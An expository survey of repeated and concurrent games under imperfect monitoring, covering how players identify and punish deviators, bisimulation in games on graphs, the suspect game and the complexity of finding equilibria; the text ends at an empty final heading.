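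Keeping a player uninformed can also help. In Sekiguchi's model, players choose after each round whether to look at what the others did, and they receive their payoffs only when the game ends. Suppose that in the game of heads and tails, all three players agree to choose heads in some rounds and to have only Ann choose tails in the rest, and suppose that Carol never looks.

Ann is tempted to choose heads when she should choose tails, because everyone would then match. If she does, Bob sees it, and he and Ann choose tails from then on while Carol keeps choosing heads. Everyone gets 0, and neither Ann nor Bob can change that alone. Carol could end the punishment by switching to tails, but she doesn't know it is happening, so she needs no reward for taking part. With strategies of this kind, sufficiently patient players can support any average payoff between 0 and 1.

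## What is lost when a deviation is seen but the deviator is not?

Ann could punish the right player in the transfer game because she saw who had defected. If she sees only that somebody defected, permanent cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, no matter how patient the players are.

### Three failures of information

If Ann and Bob play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and neither ever learns anything about the other's choices, no threat of punishment can work, so both defect in every round. But asking questions can sometimes expose a deviation that nobody saw. Renault and Tomala (2011), in *General properties of long-run supergames*, credit the game theorist Ehud Lehrer with the exact condition for a deviation to be undetectable. A deviation is undetectable exactly when it leaves everyone else's observations unchanged and the deviator learns at least as much as they would have by keeping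 the agreement.

They illustrate the second half of this condition with a prisoner's dilemma in which Ann never sees what Bob did, and Bob sees what Ann did only if he cooperates. A trusted mediator can test Bob by privately telling Ann to defect in a few random rounds and asking Bob after every round what she did. If Bob has been defecting, he has to guess, and eventually he guesses wrong. The mediator then tells both players to defect forever. Ann's planned defections become rarer over time, so the average payoff lost to them falls to zero, and the players can get the full payoff from cooperation in the long run. Without the mediator, they get only the payoff from mutual defection.

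A deviation can also be obvious while its author remains unknown, as when three people share a lake and see only the total catch.

Finally, some of the innocent players may know who deviated while others don't. Grim trigger with a targeted punishment needs more than one informed player, because the innocent players have to act together against the deviator. According to Berwanger and Ramanujam's *Deviator Detection Under Imperfect Monitoring* (2017), the deviator's identity must first become common knowledge among them, meaning that they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on.

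### When two deviations look the same

A player can react only to what that player has observed. Let oᵢ(h) stand for everything player i has seen in history h, including player i's own actions. A strategy σᵢ must then satisfy

σᵢ(h) = σᵢ(h′) whenever oᵢ(h) = oᵢ(h′).

A player must therefore react the same way whenever they have observed the same things. Deviations by two different players are indistinguishable to player i if i has observed the same things after either one. If chance plays a part, both deviations must produce the same observations for i with the same probabilities.

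This restriction applies to each player separately, so an uninformed player may get help from an informed one. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (Bouyer, 2017) gives an example with three players. When the second player sees a green signal, she knows that either the first or the third has deviated, but not which, so she has to choose one action for both cases. The innocent suspect knows that the other is guilty and can choose an action against that player. In this example, the second player's single action and the innocent suspect's tailored one are together enough to deter both suspects.

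### The imitation argument

In the transfer game, that kind of help isn't enough. Suppose Bob and Carol see all actions but Ann sees only her own payoff, which is 3 times the number of cooperators among the other two. If her payoff falls from 6 to 3, she knows that one of them defected, but not which. Her transfers don't affect her own payoff, so she can't learn anything by trying different ones.

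If Bob defected, Carol knows it. But defecting in return only reduces his payoff from 11 to 8, which is still more than the 6 he gets under the agreement, so she needs Ann's help to deter him.

Suppose that there were an equilibrium in which Bob and Carol cooperate in every round. The strategies behind it can be as complicated as one likes. Now compare two deviations:

- Bob defects in the first round. From then on, he does whatever an innocent Bob would do if Carol had defected in that round.
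- Carol defects in the first round. From then on, she does whatever an innocent Carol would do if Bob had defected in that round.

| | Bob is the deviator | Carol is the deviator |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's payoff in round 1** | 3 | 3 |
| **Bob's later behaviour** | Pretends that Carol defected | Responds to Carol's defection |
| **Carol's later behaviour** | Responds to Bob's defection | Pretends that Bob defected |

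Ann has seen the same thing in both cases, so she does the same thing in round 2. Bob and Carol each act the same way in both cases too, honestly in one and as a pretence in the other. Round 2 is therefore identical in the two cases and gives all three players the same new information, so round 3 is identical too, and so on forever, leaving the first round as the only difference. If the players randomise, their actions after the first round have the same probabilities in both cases.

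Let b and c be Bob's and Carol's average discounted payoffs from round 2 onwards. These are the same whoever deviated. A lone defector gets 11 in the first round, so the two deviations are worth

- to Bob, if he deviates: 11(1 − δ) + δb
- to Carol, if she deviates: 11(1 − δ) + δc

Bob's and Carol's payoffs add up to at least 12 in every round, whatever anyone does, so b + c ≥ 12. The two deviations are therefore worth at least

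22(1 − δ) + 12δ = 12 + 10(1 − δ)

in total. Under the agreement, Bob and Carol get 12 between them. Since 10(1 − δ) is positive for every δ below 1, at least one of the two must gain by deviating, and the supposed equilibrium isn't one.

The agreement still gives every player more than the minmax value, but no discount factor can sustain it now that the players can't see who defected. When everyone could see this, a discount factor of 5/6 was enough.

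Which of the two players gains depends on Ann's response. Suppose that δ = 0.9, so the agreement is worth 60 to each player, and that Bob and Carol both defect in every round after the first defection.

| Ann's response when her payoff falls to 3 | Bob's total if he deviates | Carol's total if she deviates |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes 3 from Bob in every later round** | 56 | 110 |
| **Takes 3 from Carol in every later round** | 110 | 56 |
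| **Does nothing** | 83 | 83 |

Ann can deter one of the two players only by making defection extremely attractive to the other. If she tosses a coin in each round to decide whom to punish, the expected totals are the same as if she did nothing.

### Why accusations cancel out

Carol knows when Bob has defected, but Ann can't identify him from Carol's word alone. Bob accuses Carol in return, and Ann would hear the same two accusations if Carol had defected.

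Longer questioning doesn't help either. Bob knows what an innocent Bob would have seen and said, so he can give the same answers. In the imitation argument, messages are part of the behaviour that the deviator copies. If the agreement lets innocent players show good faith through a gesture that lowers their payoff, such as cooperating for ten rounds, the guilty player can do the same. The calculation already allows for this loss, because b + c is at least 12 whatever the players do.

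Renault and Tomala show how much this can rule out in another three-player game. One player sees nothing and always gets 0, while the other two see each other's actions perfectly. The uninformed player can give 2 to either of them and nothing to the other, or choose a third action under which a deviator can secure at least 1. Both informed players have a minmax value of 0. If everyone saw everything, patient players could sustain an agreement that gave the informed players 0.5 each. But each informed player can deviate in every round and report that the other is deviating. Whatever the uninformed player does in response, these two deviations earn at least 2 in total. The players therefore cannot sustain any agreement that gives the pair less than 2 in total, even if a trusted mediator collects private reports from everyone and advises the players what to do.

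In the transfer game, the imitation argument guarantees one of the suspects a gain of at least 5, but only once, which very patient players might regard as small. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, gives an example in which the gain recurs. Two players are supposed to choose a particular action every round and earn 1 each, and a third player learns from her payoff only whether their actions match. Either of the two can instead toss a coin each round to choose an action. The actions then match half the time, whichever player is tossing the coin. The deviator also invents a history in which the other player was tossing the coin, and sends the messages an innocent player would send after it. Any action by the third player that punishes one suspect rewards the other. The average payoffs per round that the two players would get from their own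 deviations add up to at least 4, compared with 2 under the agreement.

Asking players for reports can even add suspects. *Communication equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with imperfect monitoring* (Renault and Tomala, 2004) gives an example in which only the third player receives an informative signal, and a mediator relies on that player to report it. When the third player reports a bad signal, the first or second player may have deviated, or the third may have lied.

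### What would tell the suspects apart

A witness with no stake in the outcome would solve Ann's problem. Suppose Dave sees who defects and his payoff is the same whatever happens. He has no reason to lie, and Bob can't copy Dave's testimony as he can copy Carol's. Ann can also be sure that Dave isn't the lone deviator, because her payoff falls only if Bob or Carol defects. So she can take 3 from whichever of the two Dave names, and cooperation is again possible if δ ≥ 5/6.

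A witness can help identify the deviator without seeing everything. In Laclau's networks, players see only their own payoffs, which depend on what their neighbours do. If Ann suspects Bob and Carol, a player who is a neighbour of Bob but not of Carol can help, because that player would notice a deviation by Bob but not one by Carol. Laclau shows that a folk theorem holds for all the payoff functions she considers exactly when no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other. Adding links can therefore make deviators harder to identify. If all players are neighbours, everyone notices a deviation, but nobody may be able to tell who is responsible.

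Self-interested witnesses can be enough if each player is observed by more than one of them. In the transfer game, only Carol sees what Bob does, so if they disagree, nobody else can tell who is lying. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, show that if players can make public announcements and at least two others observe each player, sufficiently patient players can attain the individually rational payoffs. How protocols can use such testimony to reveal the deviator is a separate problem.

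Evidence that nobody can forge would also work. In Renault and Tomala's model, players can say what they have just done but can't prove it. Suppose instead that players could get a receipt only by cooperating. Ann could ask Bob and Carol for their receipts after each round and punish whoever failed to produce one. If Bob had defected, he could still accuse Carol, but he couldn't produce a receipt as an innocent Bob would, so the imitation argument would fail.

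### Deterring every suspect

Ann also wouldn't need to know who defected if she could destroy 3 of Bob's payoff and 3 of Carol's without reducing her own. After her payoff first fell to 3, she could do this in every round while Bob and Carol both defected. Each of them would then get 8 − 3 = 5, whoever had defected first. This shared punishment would support cooperation under the same condition as the targeted one, δ ≥ 5/6. Ann's ignorance is harmful in the original game because she can only move money between the suspects.

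The same reasoning applies to any agreement. The suspect set consists of every player whose lone deviation would explain what the players saw. The reaction must leave every suspect no better off than under the agreement. A targeted punishment is enough if there is only one suspect, but the players need a common punishment if everyone is a suspect. If there are several suspects but not everyone is one, the punishment must deter all of them but may benefit the other players.

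Renault and Tomala call payoffs that satisfy this requirement jointly rational. They prove that very patient players who can communicate with a mediator's help can sustain exactly those feasible payoffs that are jointly rational and leave nobody with a profitable undetectable deviation. Joint rationality is the same as individual rationality when there are only two players, because they can always punish each other at the same time, but it can be much more demanding when there are three or more.

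## Does it matter whether strategies react to actions, states or labels?

Which players are suspects depends on what the others have observed. In computer science, the definition of a strategy often determines what players can observe, and it can also determine whether a game has an equilibrium.

### Games on graphs

Computer scientists use games to analyse programs, robots and network devices that act at the same time and have different aims. Their usual model is a concurrent game on a graph, which consists of

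- players
- states, including one in which the game starts
- the actions that each player can choose in each state
- a transition function T, where T(s, a₁, …, aₙ) is the next state if the players choose the actions a₁, …, aₙ in state s
- labels, which list the basic facts that are true in each state, such as "the channel is busy".

The game has infinitely many rounds. In each round, all the players choose their actions simultaneously, and the game moves to the next state. Two states may have the same label.

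Players in these games usually have goals instead of payoffs. A goal divides the infinite plays into those that satisfy the player and those that don't. Modellers often write goals as formulas of linear temporal logic, in which Fp means p is true at some point and Gp means p is always true. There is no discount factor, so patience doesn't matter. A player who reaches their goal under the agreement has no reason to deviate. The others only need to deter players who miss their goals, by making sure that deviating wouldn't let them reach those goals.

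### Three records of the same play

*Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three ways of recording a play and defines a type of strategy for each.

- A computation is the sequence of all the players' actions. A computation-based strategy can react to everything that anyone has done.
- A run is the sequence of states. A run-based strategy can react only to the states that the game has passed through.
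- A trace is the sequence of labels. A trace-based strategy can react only to the facts that were true in those states.

The actions determine the states, and the states determine the labels. But different actions can lead to the same state, and different states can have the same label, so at either step the players may lose the information that identifies a deviator.

Suppose Ann monitors a radio channel that Bob, Carol and Dave have agreed not to use for now. Bob and Carol share a transmitter in the north, and Dave has one in the south. The state shows which transmitters are on, but the label shows only whether the channel is busy.

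| | Actions of Bob, Carol and Dave | State | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody transmits** | off, off, off | both transmitters off | quiet |
| **Bob transmits** | on, off, off | north on | busy |
| **Carol transmits** | off, on, off | north on | busy |
| **Dave transmits** | off, off, on | south on | busy |

If Bob transmits and Ann can see actions, she suspects only Bob. If she sees states, she suspects Bob and Carol. If she sees labels, she suspects all three.

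In the proof of the folk theorem, players can react to everyone's actions, so their strategies are computation-based. Computer scientists conventionally use run-based strategies, which depend only on the states visited. Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, consider run-based strategies appropriate for distributed systems, where players can see only the effects of one another's actions.

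### An equilibrium that depends on two copies of a state

Gutierrez and colleagues show how much the choice matters with a game for three players. Call them Bob, Carol and Ann. Their goals concern two facts, p and q:

- Bob wants p to be true at some point: Fp.
- Carol wants q to be true at some point: Fq.
- Ann wants neither ever to be true: G¬(p ∨ q).

The game starts in state s₀. It can then move to s₁ or s₁′, which are copies of each other, and from there to s₂, s₃ or s₄, where it stays forever. p is true only in s₂, and q is true only in s₃.

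Bob and Carol always choose a or b, while Ann chooses a, b, a′ or b′. The prime makes no difference in the first round. If Bob and Carol choose the same letter, the game moves straight to s₄. Otherwise, one of them chooses a different letter from Ann, and the next state depends on which one.

| Bob | Carol | Ann | Who differs from the other two | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | anything | – | s₄ |
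| b | b | anything | – | s₄ |
| b | a | a or a′ | Bob | s₁ |
| a | b | b or b′ | Bob | s₁ |
| a | b | a or a′ | Carol | s₁′ |
| b | a | b or b′ | Carol | s₁′ |

In s₁ and s₁′, Ann plays against Carol if she has a prime and against Bob otherwise. She has to match her opponent's letter.

| Ann's action in s₁ or s₁′ | Next state |
|---|---|
| a | s₂ (p is true) if Bob chooses b, otherwise s₄ |
| b | s₂ (p is true) if Bob chooses a, otherwise s₄ |
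| a′ | s₃ (q is true) if Carol chooses b, otherwise s₄ |
| b′ | s₃ (q is true) if Carol chooses a, otherwise s₄ |

Whatever they do, Bob can't reach his goal when Ann plays against Carol, and Carol can't reach hers when Ann plays against Bob. Ann can therefore be certain of stopping either one, but no action is certain to stop both.

If all three agree to choose a in the first round, the game moves to s₄ and stays there, so Ann reaches her goal and Bob and Carol miss theirs. This agreement is still an equilibrium if neither Bob nor Carol can do better by deviating alone. Suppose Ann plans to choose a′ in s₁ and b in s₁′.

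| Deviation | Next state | Ann's response | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob chooses b** | s₁ | a′, against Carol | q becomes true or nothing does |
| **Carol chooses b** | s₁′ | b, against Bob | p becomes true or nothing does |

Bob can't make p true by deviating, and Carol can't make q true, so Ann can tell from the state who deviated and punish that player. The agreement is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though Ann's strategy reacts only to states.

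The equilibrium isn't subgame perfect, because no choice of actions is stable at s₁ or s₁′. If Ann matches her opponent's letter, her opponent would rather have chosen the other one. If she doesn't, she would rather have matched.

### Merging the copies

The same actions lead from s₁ and s₁′ to the same final states, so s₁′ seems redundant. Suppose we merge the two into a single state s₁, which the game reaches whenever Bob and Carol choose different letters in the first round.

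If Ann now sees s₁ when everyone should have chosen a, she knows that either Bob or Carol chose b, but not which. She has to plan one action for both cases, and each of the four actions fails in one of them.

| Ann's planned action in s₁ | Who gains by deviating | How |
|---|---|---|
| a | Bob | Chooses b, then b |
| b | Bob | Chooses b, then a |
| a′ | Carol | Chooses b, then b |
| b′ | Carol | Chooses b, then a |

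If Bob deviated, Carol knows it, but she can't help stop him because her letter has no effect when Ann plays against Bob. In the previous section's terms, Ann has two suspects and no punishment that deters both.

The merged game has no other equilibrium in run-based strategies either. There are three cases to check.

- If p or q becomes true, Ann misses her goal. She could have reached it by matching the other player's letter in s₁.
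- If the game passes through s₁ to s₄, Ann matched either Bob or Carol. That player could have reached their goal by choosing the other letter.
- If the game goes straight to s₄, Bob and Carol chose the same letter in the first round. Either of them could have reached s₁ by choosing the other letter, and whatever Ann planned to do there, one of them could have gone on to win.

This doesn't contradict Nash's existence theorem, because the theorem allows mixed strategies and the strategies here are deterministic. But randomising wouldn't make the agreement stable, because whatever probabilities Ann used in s₁, Bob or Carol would have some chance of winning by deviating, and they have none under the agreement.

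### Why software would merge them

The two games are bisimilar, which is a standard way of saying that two systems behave identically. Two systems are bisimilar if it is possible to pair up their states so that the starting states form a pair and, for every pair (s, t),

- s and t have the same label
- if some combination of actions leads from s to a state u, the same combination leads from t to a state w such that (u, w) is also a pair
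- if some combination of actions leads from t to a state w, the same combination leads from s to a state u such that (u, w) is also a pair.

A state may belong to more than one pair. In the example, both s₁ and s₁′ pair with the merged state, and every other state pairs with its counterpart. An observer who recorded all the actions and labels could never tell which of the two games the players were playing.

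Model checkers are programs that test whether a system meets a requirement by examining its possible states. A system can have an enormous number of states, so these programs save work by merging bisimilar ones. Virtually every model checker does this, according to Gutierrez and colleagues. Merging never changes whether a requirement written in a standard temporal logic holds, because bisimilar systems satisfy the same formulas in these logics.

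But merging can change whether the system has an equilibrium. A program that simplified the example before analysing it would find no equilibrium, although the original game has one. Similarly, if engineers replace a component with another that behaves identically, the new system will pass the same temporal logic tests, but its equilibria may differ.

A definition of equivalence designed for strategic settings doesn't solve the problem. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that the two games are equivalent even under alternating bisimulation, which compares what individual players can bring about. They also discuss Strategy Logic, a language for describing what players can achieve. One of its formulas states that a Nash equilibrium exists, and with run-based strategies this formula is true of the original game and false of the merged one.

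### Three repairs

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that bisimilar games have corresponding equilibria if the players use any of three other types of strategy.

Computation-based strategies react only to actions. Bisimilar games allow exactly the same sequences of actions, so such a strategy can be used unchanged in either game, and the players who follow it take the same actions in both. A deviation that is profitable in one game is also profitable in the other. In the merged game, Ann sees whether Bob or Carol chose b, so she can respond to Bob's deviation with a′ and to Carol's with b.

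Trace-based strategies work for a similar reason, since bisimilar games also produce the same sequences of labels. With these strategies, though, Ann can't punish correctly even in the original game, because s₁ and s₁′ have the same label. s₄ has that label too, so she can't even see that somebody has deviated.

The third repair keeps run-based strategies but requires a player to choose the same action after any two histories that have the same length and bisimilar states at every step. Gutierrez and colleagues call such strategies bisimulation-invariant and compare the restriction to the usual rule that players must act alike after histories they can't tell apart. Each bisimulation-invariant strategy in one game has exactly one counterpart in the other. Ann can now see that somebody has deviated, because s₁ and s₄ aren't bisimilar, but she has to treat s₁ and s₁′ alike.

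| What strategies react to | Original game | Merged game |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | Has an equilibrium | Has an equilibrium |
| **States** | Has an equilibrium | Has none |
| **States, but treating bisimilar ones alike** | Has none | Has none |
| **Labels** | Has none | Has none |

All three repairs make it safe to merge states, but they differ on whether Ann can sustain the agreement. The appropriate repair depends on what the players can observe. If nobody can see individual actions, an analysis that uses computation-based strategies may find equilibria that the actual players couldn't sustain.

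If Ann can tell s₁ from s₁′, for instance because a different warning light comes on, the modeller can avoid this disagreement by recording the light in the labels. The two states are then no longer bisimilar, so a model checker won't merge them, and the agreement is an equilibrium under all four types of strategy. If she can't tell them apart, her run-based strategy relies on a difference that exists only in the diagram.

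*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) adopted computation-based strategies for EVE, a program that searches for equilibria in games with temporal logic goals. EVE found an equilibrium in each of two bisimilar systems. Two other programs, PRALINE and MCMAS, could not find one in both.

### More information helps the punishers, not the deviator

Letting players react to actions gives everyone more information, including the deviator, but it does not destroy equilibria. Every trace-based equilibrium has a run-based counterpart, and every run-based equilibrium has a computation-based counterpart. In each counterpart, the players behave as before and ignore the additional information.

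That information would not help a deviator. Suppose that Bob can't gain by deviating when all strategies are run-based, and that he alone starts to see everyone's actions. The others' strategies are fixed and deterministic, so he could already work out how they would respond to anything he did. Any successful deviation therefore amounts to a list of actions, one for each round. Bob can follow this list without observing anything, so it would have worked without the new information too.

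Gutierrez and colleagues compare this to the relationship between pure and mixed strategies. An equilibrium in pure strategies is still an equilibrium when players can randomise, because a player who could gain by randomising could also gain with some pure strategy.

Ann is different because she has to be ready for more than one deviation. She can't work out in advance whether Bob or Carol will deviate, so she may need to observe which of them does. This is why the correspondence doesn't hold in reverse. In the merged game, the agreement is an equilibrium if Ann reacts to actions but not if she reacts to states. In the original game, it is an equilibrium if she reacts to states but not if she reacts to labels.

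The comparison between actions and states holds only if the players' actions determine the next state. If the same actions can lead to different states, players who see only actions may not know which state they have reached, so a computation-based strategy can't always do what a run-based one can. Even so, Gutierrez and colleagues show that merging bisimilar states preserves both computation-based and trace-based equilibria.

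### When it is safe to react to states

If a two-player game has a run-based equilibrium and both players' goals depend only on labels, the game still has at least one run-based equilibrium after its bisimilar states are merged. Goals that depend only on labels include all those written in linear temporal logic.

The reason is that each player has only one possible opponent. In an equilibrium, if Bob misses his goal, Ann's strategy must stop him whatever he does. Suppose she has one way of stopping him in s₁ and another in s₁′. The two states are bisimilar, so the same plays of labels can follow from either, and whatever stops Bob in one also stops him in the other. If the states are merged, Ann can use either method. This isn't possible in the three-player game, because the method that works in s₁ stops Bob and the one that works in s₁′ stops Carol.

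*Synthesising Full-Information Protocols* describes a related fact as folklore: in perfect-information games on graphs, a strategy that guarantees a player's goal carries over to any bisimilar version of the game.

*Synthesising Full-Information Protocols* (2023) states the fact for a player with a single aim. Ann has a single aim when Bob is her only opponent, but not when she has to stop Bob in one case and Carol in the other.

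Goals that depend on states rather than labels are also safe with two players, but only if they treat two sequences of actions alike whenever the sequences lead through the same states in either version of the game. The same applies to sequences connected by a chain of such matches.

If goals depend on the actions themselves, merging can be unsafe even with only two players. Gutierrez and colleagues show this by replacing the two suspects with two deviations by the same player. Bob is supposed to choose a in the first round, but he can also choose b, which leads to s₁, or c, which leads to s₁′. Ann then has her usual four actions.

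- After b, Bob wins if Ann chooses a or b and he chooses the other letter.
- After c, Bob wins if Ann chooses a′ or b′ and his letter differs from hers.

Ann reaches her goal if Bob chooses a in the first round or if her letter matches his in the second. In the original game she can deter him by responding to b with a′ and to c with b. Once the copies are merged, she knows that Bob deviated but not how, and each of her actions fails against one of his deviations. The merged game has no run-based equilibrium. Choosing the right punishment can therefore require knowing what the deviator did as well as who deviated.

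The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a similar problem, since its payoffs depend on actions. Suppose a modeller gives it a starting state and four others, one for each combination of actions in the last round, all with the same label. Players who see the states know what the other player did, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation. But all five states are bisimilar, and merging them leaves a single state that the game always returns to. Players who see only that state learn nothing about each other's actions, so they defect in every round.

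With any number of players, strategies can safely react to states if the next state always shows which action each player chose. This is true of what Gutierrez and colleagues call Boolean game structures, where each player controls a separate set of facts and chooses which of them will be true in the next state. If Bob controls p and Carol controls q, the next label shows what each of them chose. Actions, states and labels then carry the same information, and two different histories are never bisimilar at every step. Merging bisimilar states therefore can't hide who deviated, whichever type of strategy the players use.

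Players who see states can also identify a deviator if they take turns. Only one player chooses in each state, so the first departure from the agreed path must have been made by the player whose turn it was. *On Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Turn-Based Reachability Timed Games* (2020) treats it as natural to require that two states be bisimilar only if the same player moves in both. Merging bisimilar states then doesn't hide whose turn it was.

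## How can the players punish everyone under suspicion?

Players who see states but not actions may have to punish several suspects at once. Bouyer and colleagues devised the suspect game to determine whether they can. It turns a game with any number of players into a two-player game in which Eve defends an agreement and Adam looks for a profitable deviation.

### Who could have done it?

Suppose the game is in state s, the agreement calls for the actions a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and the next state turns out to be t. A player is a suspect for this step if they could have produced t by changing only their own action:

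Susp(s, t, a) = { i : T(s, bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = t for some action bᵢ available to player i }.

In the radio example, Bob and Carol share the north transmitter, Dave has the south one, and all three have agreed to stay off the air while Ann monitors the channel.

| Next state | Suspects |
|---|---|
| **Both transmitters off** | Everyone |
| **North on** | Bob and Carol |
| **South on** | Dave |
| **Both transmitters on** | Nobody |

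If both transmitters are off, perhaps nobody has deviated yet, so the players can't rule out any suspects at this step. If both are on, at least two players must have deviated, which a Nash equilibrium doesn't have to deter.

Over several rounds, a lone deviator must be able to explain every step. The suspect set therefore starts with all the players and keeps only those who are also suspects for the latest step:

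P₀ = all players, and Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ ∩ Susp(sₖ, sₖ₊₁, aₖ).

For example, if only Bob or Carol could have caused one surprise and only Carol or Dave could have caused the next, Carol is the only suspect left. The set of suspects never grows, so a player cleared in one round stays cleared.

### Eve and Adam

The suspect game keeps track of the current state s and the current suspect set P. Each round has three steps.

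1. Eve proposes an action for every player.
2. Adam sees the proposal and chooses the next state, t. He obeys Eve if he chooses the state that her proposal leads to.
3. The new suspect set consists of the players in P who are also suspects for the step from s to t.

Adam sees Eve's proposal first because a deviator can predict what players with deterministic strategies will do.

Since the suspect set can only shrink, it eventually stops changing. Eve wins if no remaining suspect prefers the resulting play to the agreed one. If no suspects remain, she wins automatically. When players have goals rather than payoffs, Eve wins if every remaining suspect who misses a goal under the agreement also misses it in the resulting play.

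### Two suspects, one response

To turn the radio example into a full game, suppose Bob, Carol and Dave each want to get a message through, while Ann wants the channel to stay silent. Under the agreement, nobody ever transmits. Switching on a transmitter takes one round and sending a message takes another. In the second round, Ann can block any one user or cut the power to the north transmitter. The state then shows whose message got through, if any, and the game remains in that state.

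If Adam chooses "south on", Dave is the only suspect and Eve proposes that Ann block him. If Adam chooses "north on", Eve has to deal with both Bob and Carol.

| Eve's proposal for Ann | Adam's best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Block Bob** | Carol's message gets out | Carol is still a suspect and reaches her goal, so Eve loses |
| **Block Carol** | Bob's message gets out | Bob is still a suspect and reaches his goal, so Eve loses |
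| **Cut the power** | No message gets out | Bob and Carol are both still suspects and both miss their goals, so Eve wins |

Cutting the power works no matter who switched the transmitter on, so Ann doesn't need to know who did it. It doesn't matter whether this helps Dave, because the state already rules him out as a suspect.

Eve can sometimes win without such a response if the deviator must reveal more about their identity before gaining anything. Suppose Ann can't cut the power, but each user must broadcast a personal call sign for one round before sending a message. After "north on", Eve proposes that nobody transmit. If Carol's call sign then goes out, she becomes the only suspect, and Ann can block her in time. If no call sign ever goes out, Bob and Carol both remain suspects forever, but neither sends a message. This works only if the call signs are hard to fake, because if Bob could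 broadcast Carol's, hearing it wouldn't clear either of them.

The two bisimilar games in the previous section have different suspects at s₁. Only Bob is still a suspect in the original game, while both Bob and Carol are in the merged one.

### Why a winning strategy is an equilibrium

Suppose Eve has a winning strategy that produces the agreed play as long as Adam obeys. The players can turn it into an equilibrium by each carrying out their own part of her proposals. They only need to see the states, because Eve's strategy and the states visited so far determine her earlier proposals, the current suspect set and her next proposal.

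If Bob now deviates, the states that follow are ones Adam could have chosen. Bob always remains a suspect because he caused every deviation. Since Eve's strategy wins against everything Adam can do, Bob does not prefer the result to the agreed play.

Conversely, suppose the players have a pure Nash equilibrium. Eve can propose whatever their strategies prescribe after the states visited so far. If Bob is still a suspect at the end of a play, then at each step some action of his would have produced the next state while everyone else followed Eve's proposal. Together, these actions form a single deviation by Bob that leads to this play. He can't gain from it, because the strategies are an equilibrium. The same is true of every other remaining suspect, so Eve wins.

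If Bob and Carol are both still suspects, each of them has a deviation that produces the same play. That play must therefore be no better for either of them than the agreement, even though at most one of them deviated.

Bouyer and colleagues prove that some pure Nash equilibrium produces a play exactly when Eve has a winning strategy from every point along that play. The proof requires deterministic strategies and transitions. If a transmitter could switch itself on by chance, for instance, the state "north on" wouldn't show that anyone had deviated. Another reason Bouyer and colleagues left out randomised strategies is that Ummels and Wojtczak had already proved that no algorithm can always decide whether an equilibrium in such strategies exists, even when the transitions are deterministic.

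### How large is the suspect game?

Bouyer and colleagues show that the suspect game is at most polynomially larger than the original game, even though n players have 2ⁿ possible suspect sets, if the description of the original game lists the next state for every combination of actions. A suspect must have at least two available actions, the agreed one and the one that would explain what happened. If a deviation leaves ten suspects, the list for the state where it happened must therefore have at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. At most 1,024 smaller suspect sets can follow.

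The list can grow exponentially with the number of players. A modeller can often shorten it with rules such as "if anyone transmits, the channel is busy", but finding equilibria from the shorter description can be much harder.

*PRALINE*, a program from the French computer science laboratory LSV, lets a user play against Eve. In its sample session, two wireless devices each choose a transmission power. When the user sets the first device's power to 2 while the second's is 1, the program identifies the first device as the suspect, with a payoff of 131. Eve responds by raising the second device's power to 2, which reduces the suspect's payoff to 94.

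### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

A game may have equilibria in which everyone misses their goals and others in which everyone reaches them. The constrained existence problem is therefore to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which particular players succeed or fail. Its difficulty depends on the players' goals.

- A reachability goal is to visit a target state at least once.
- A safety goal is to avoid certain states forever.
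- A Büchi goal is to visit a target state infinitely often, as a robot does if it keeps returning to its charger.

Bouyer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for reachability and safety goals. A computer can therefore check a suitable proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, but no known algorithm always finds the answer in polynomial time. For Büchi goals, they give a polynomial-time algorithm.

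With reachability goals, the checking works as follows.

1. Someone proposes a play with the required winners and losers. It can always take the form of an opening stretch followed by a loop that repeats forever. In a game with ten states, neither part needs more than 100 steps.
2. The computer finds the points in the suspect game from which Eve can win. She has to avoid every state that is the target of a remaining suspect who misses it under the agreement.
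3. The computer checks that the proposed play passes only through such points.

The second and third steps take polynomial time, so the hard part is finding a suitable play. Bouyer and colleagues show this with a game based on a logical formula. One player follows a route with a fork for each variable and chooses "true" or "false" at each one. Each clause of the formula has its own player, who wants the route to visit a choice that makes the clause true. Only the first player makes any decisions. An equilibrium that satisfies all the clause players exists exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. Finding such an assignment is a standard NP-complete problem, so finding a suitable play is hard even when nobody needs to be punished.

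Safety goals complicate Eve's task. For every suspect who fails under the agreement, she must either clear that player of suspicion or force the play into a state the player wants to avoid. The algorithm has to track which of these tasks she has completed, and each additional suspect doubles the number of possible combinations. This number remains manageable, as before, because there can be many suspects only if the list of transitions is already long.

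Büchi goals are easier because a play that stays in a region where every state is reachable from every other can visit all of those states infinitely often. One player's target in the region therefore doesn't rule out another's, and the algorithm can examine such regions instead of individual routes.

### Equilibria that satisfy more players

*The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Bhaduri, 2025) uses the suspect game to look for equilibria that satisfy at least a given number of players, whoever they are. This is about as hard as looking for equilibria with winners chosen in advance. It is NP-complete for reachability and safety goals and polynomial for Büchi goals. For reachability and safety, only the first step of the algorithm changes, because the proposed play must now have enough winners. Eve's task stays the same.

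Bhaduri also considers Pareto optimal equilibria, meaning that no play, from an equilibrium or not, satisfies all the same players and at least one more. This problem is again polynomial for Büchi goals. For reachability and safety goals, Bhaduri argues that it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, but the argument has a gap. It uses games where one player makes all the choices and is satisfied with any outcome, so every play comes from an equilibrium. Some play is always Pareto optimal, so the answer is "yes" even when the formula cannot be true.

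Bhaduri's algorithm for these goals can also give the wrong answer. It finds the largest number of winners in any equilibrium and answers "no" if some other play has more winners. Suppose that one equilibrium satisfies Ann and Bob, another satisfies only Dave, and a play that isn't an equilibrium satisfies Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose also that no play satisfies Dave together with anyone else. Then Dave's equilibrium is Pareto optimal, but the algorithm answers "no".

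### When players don't see the state

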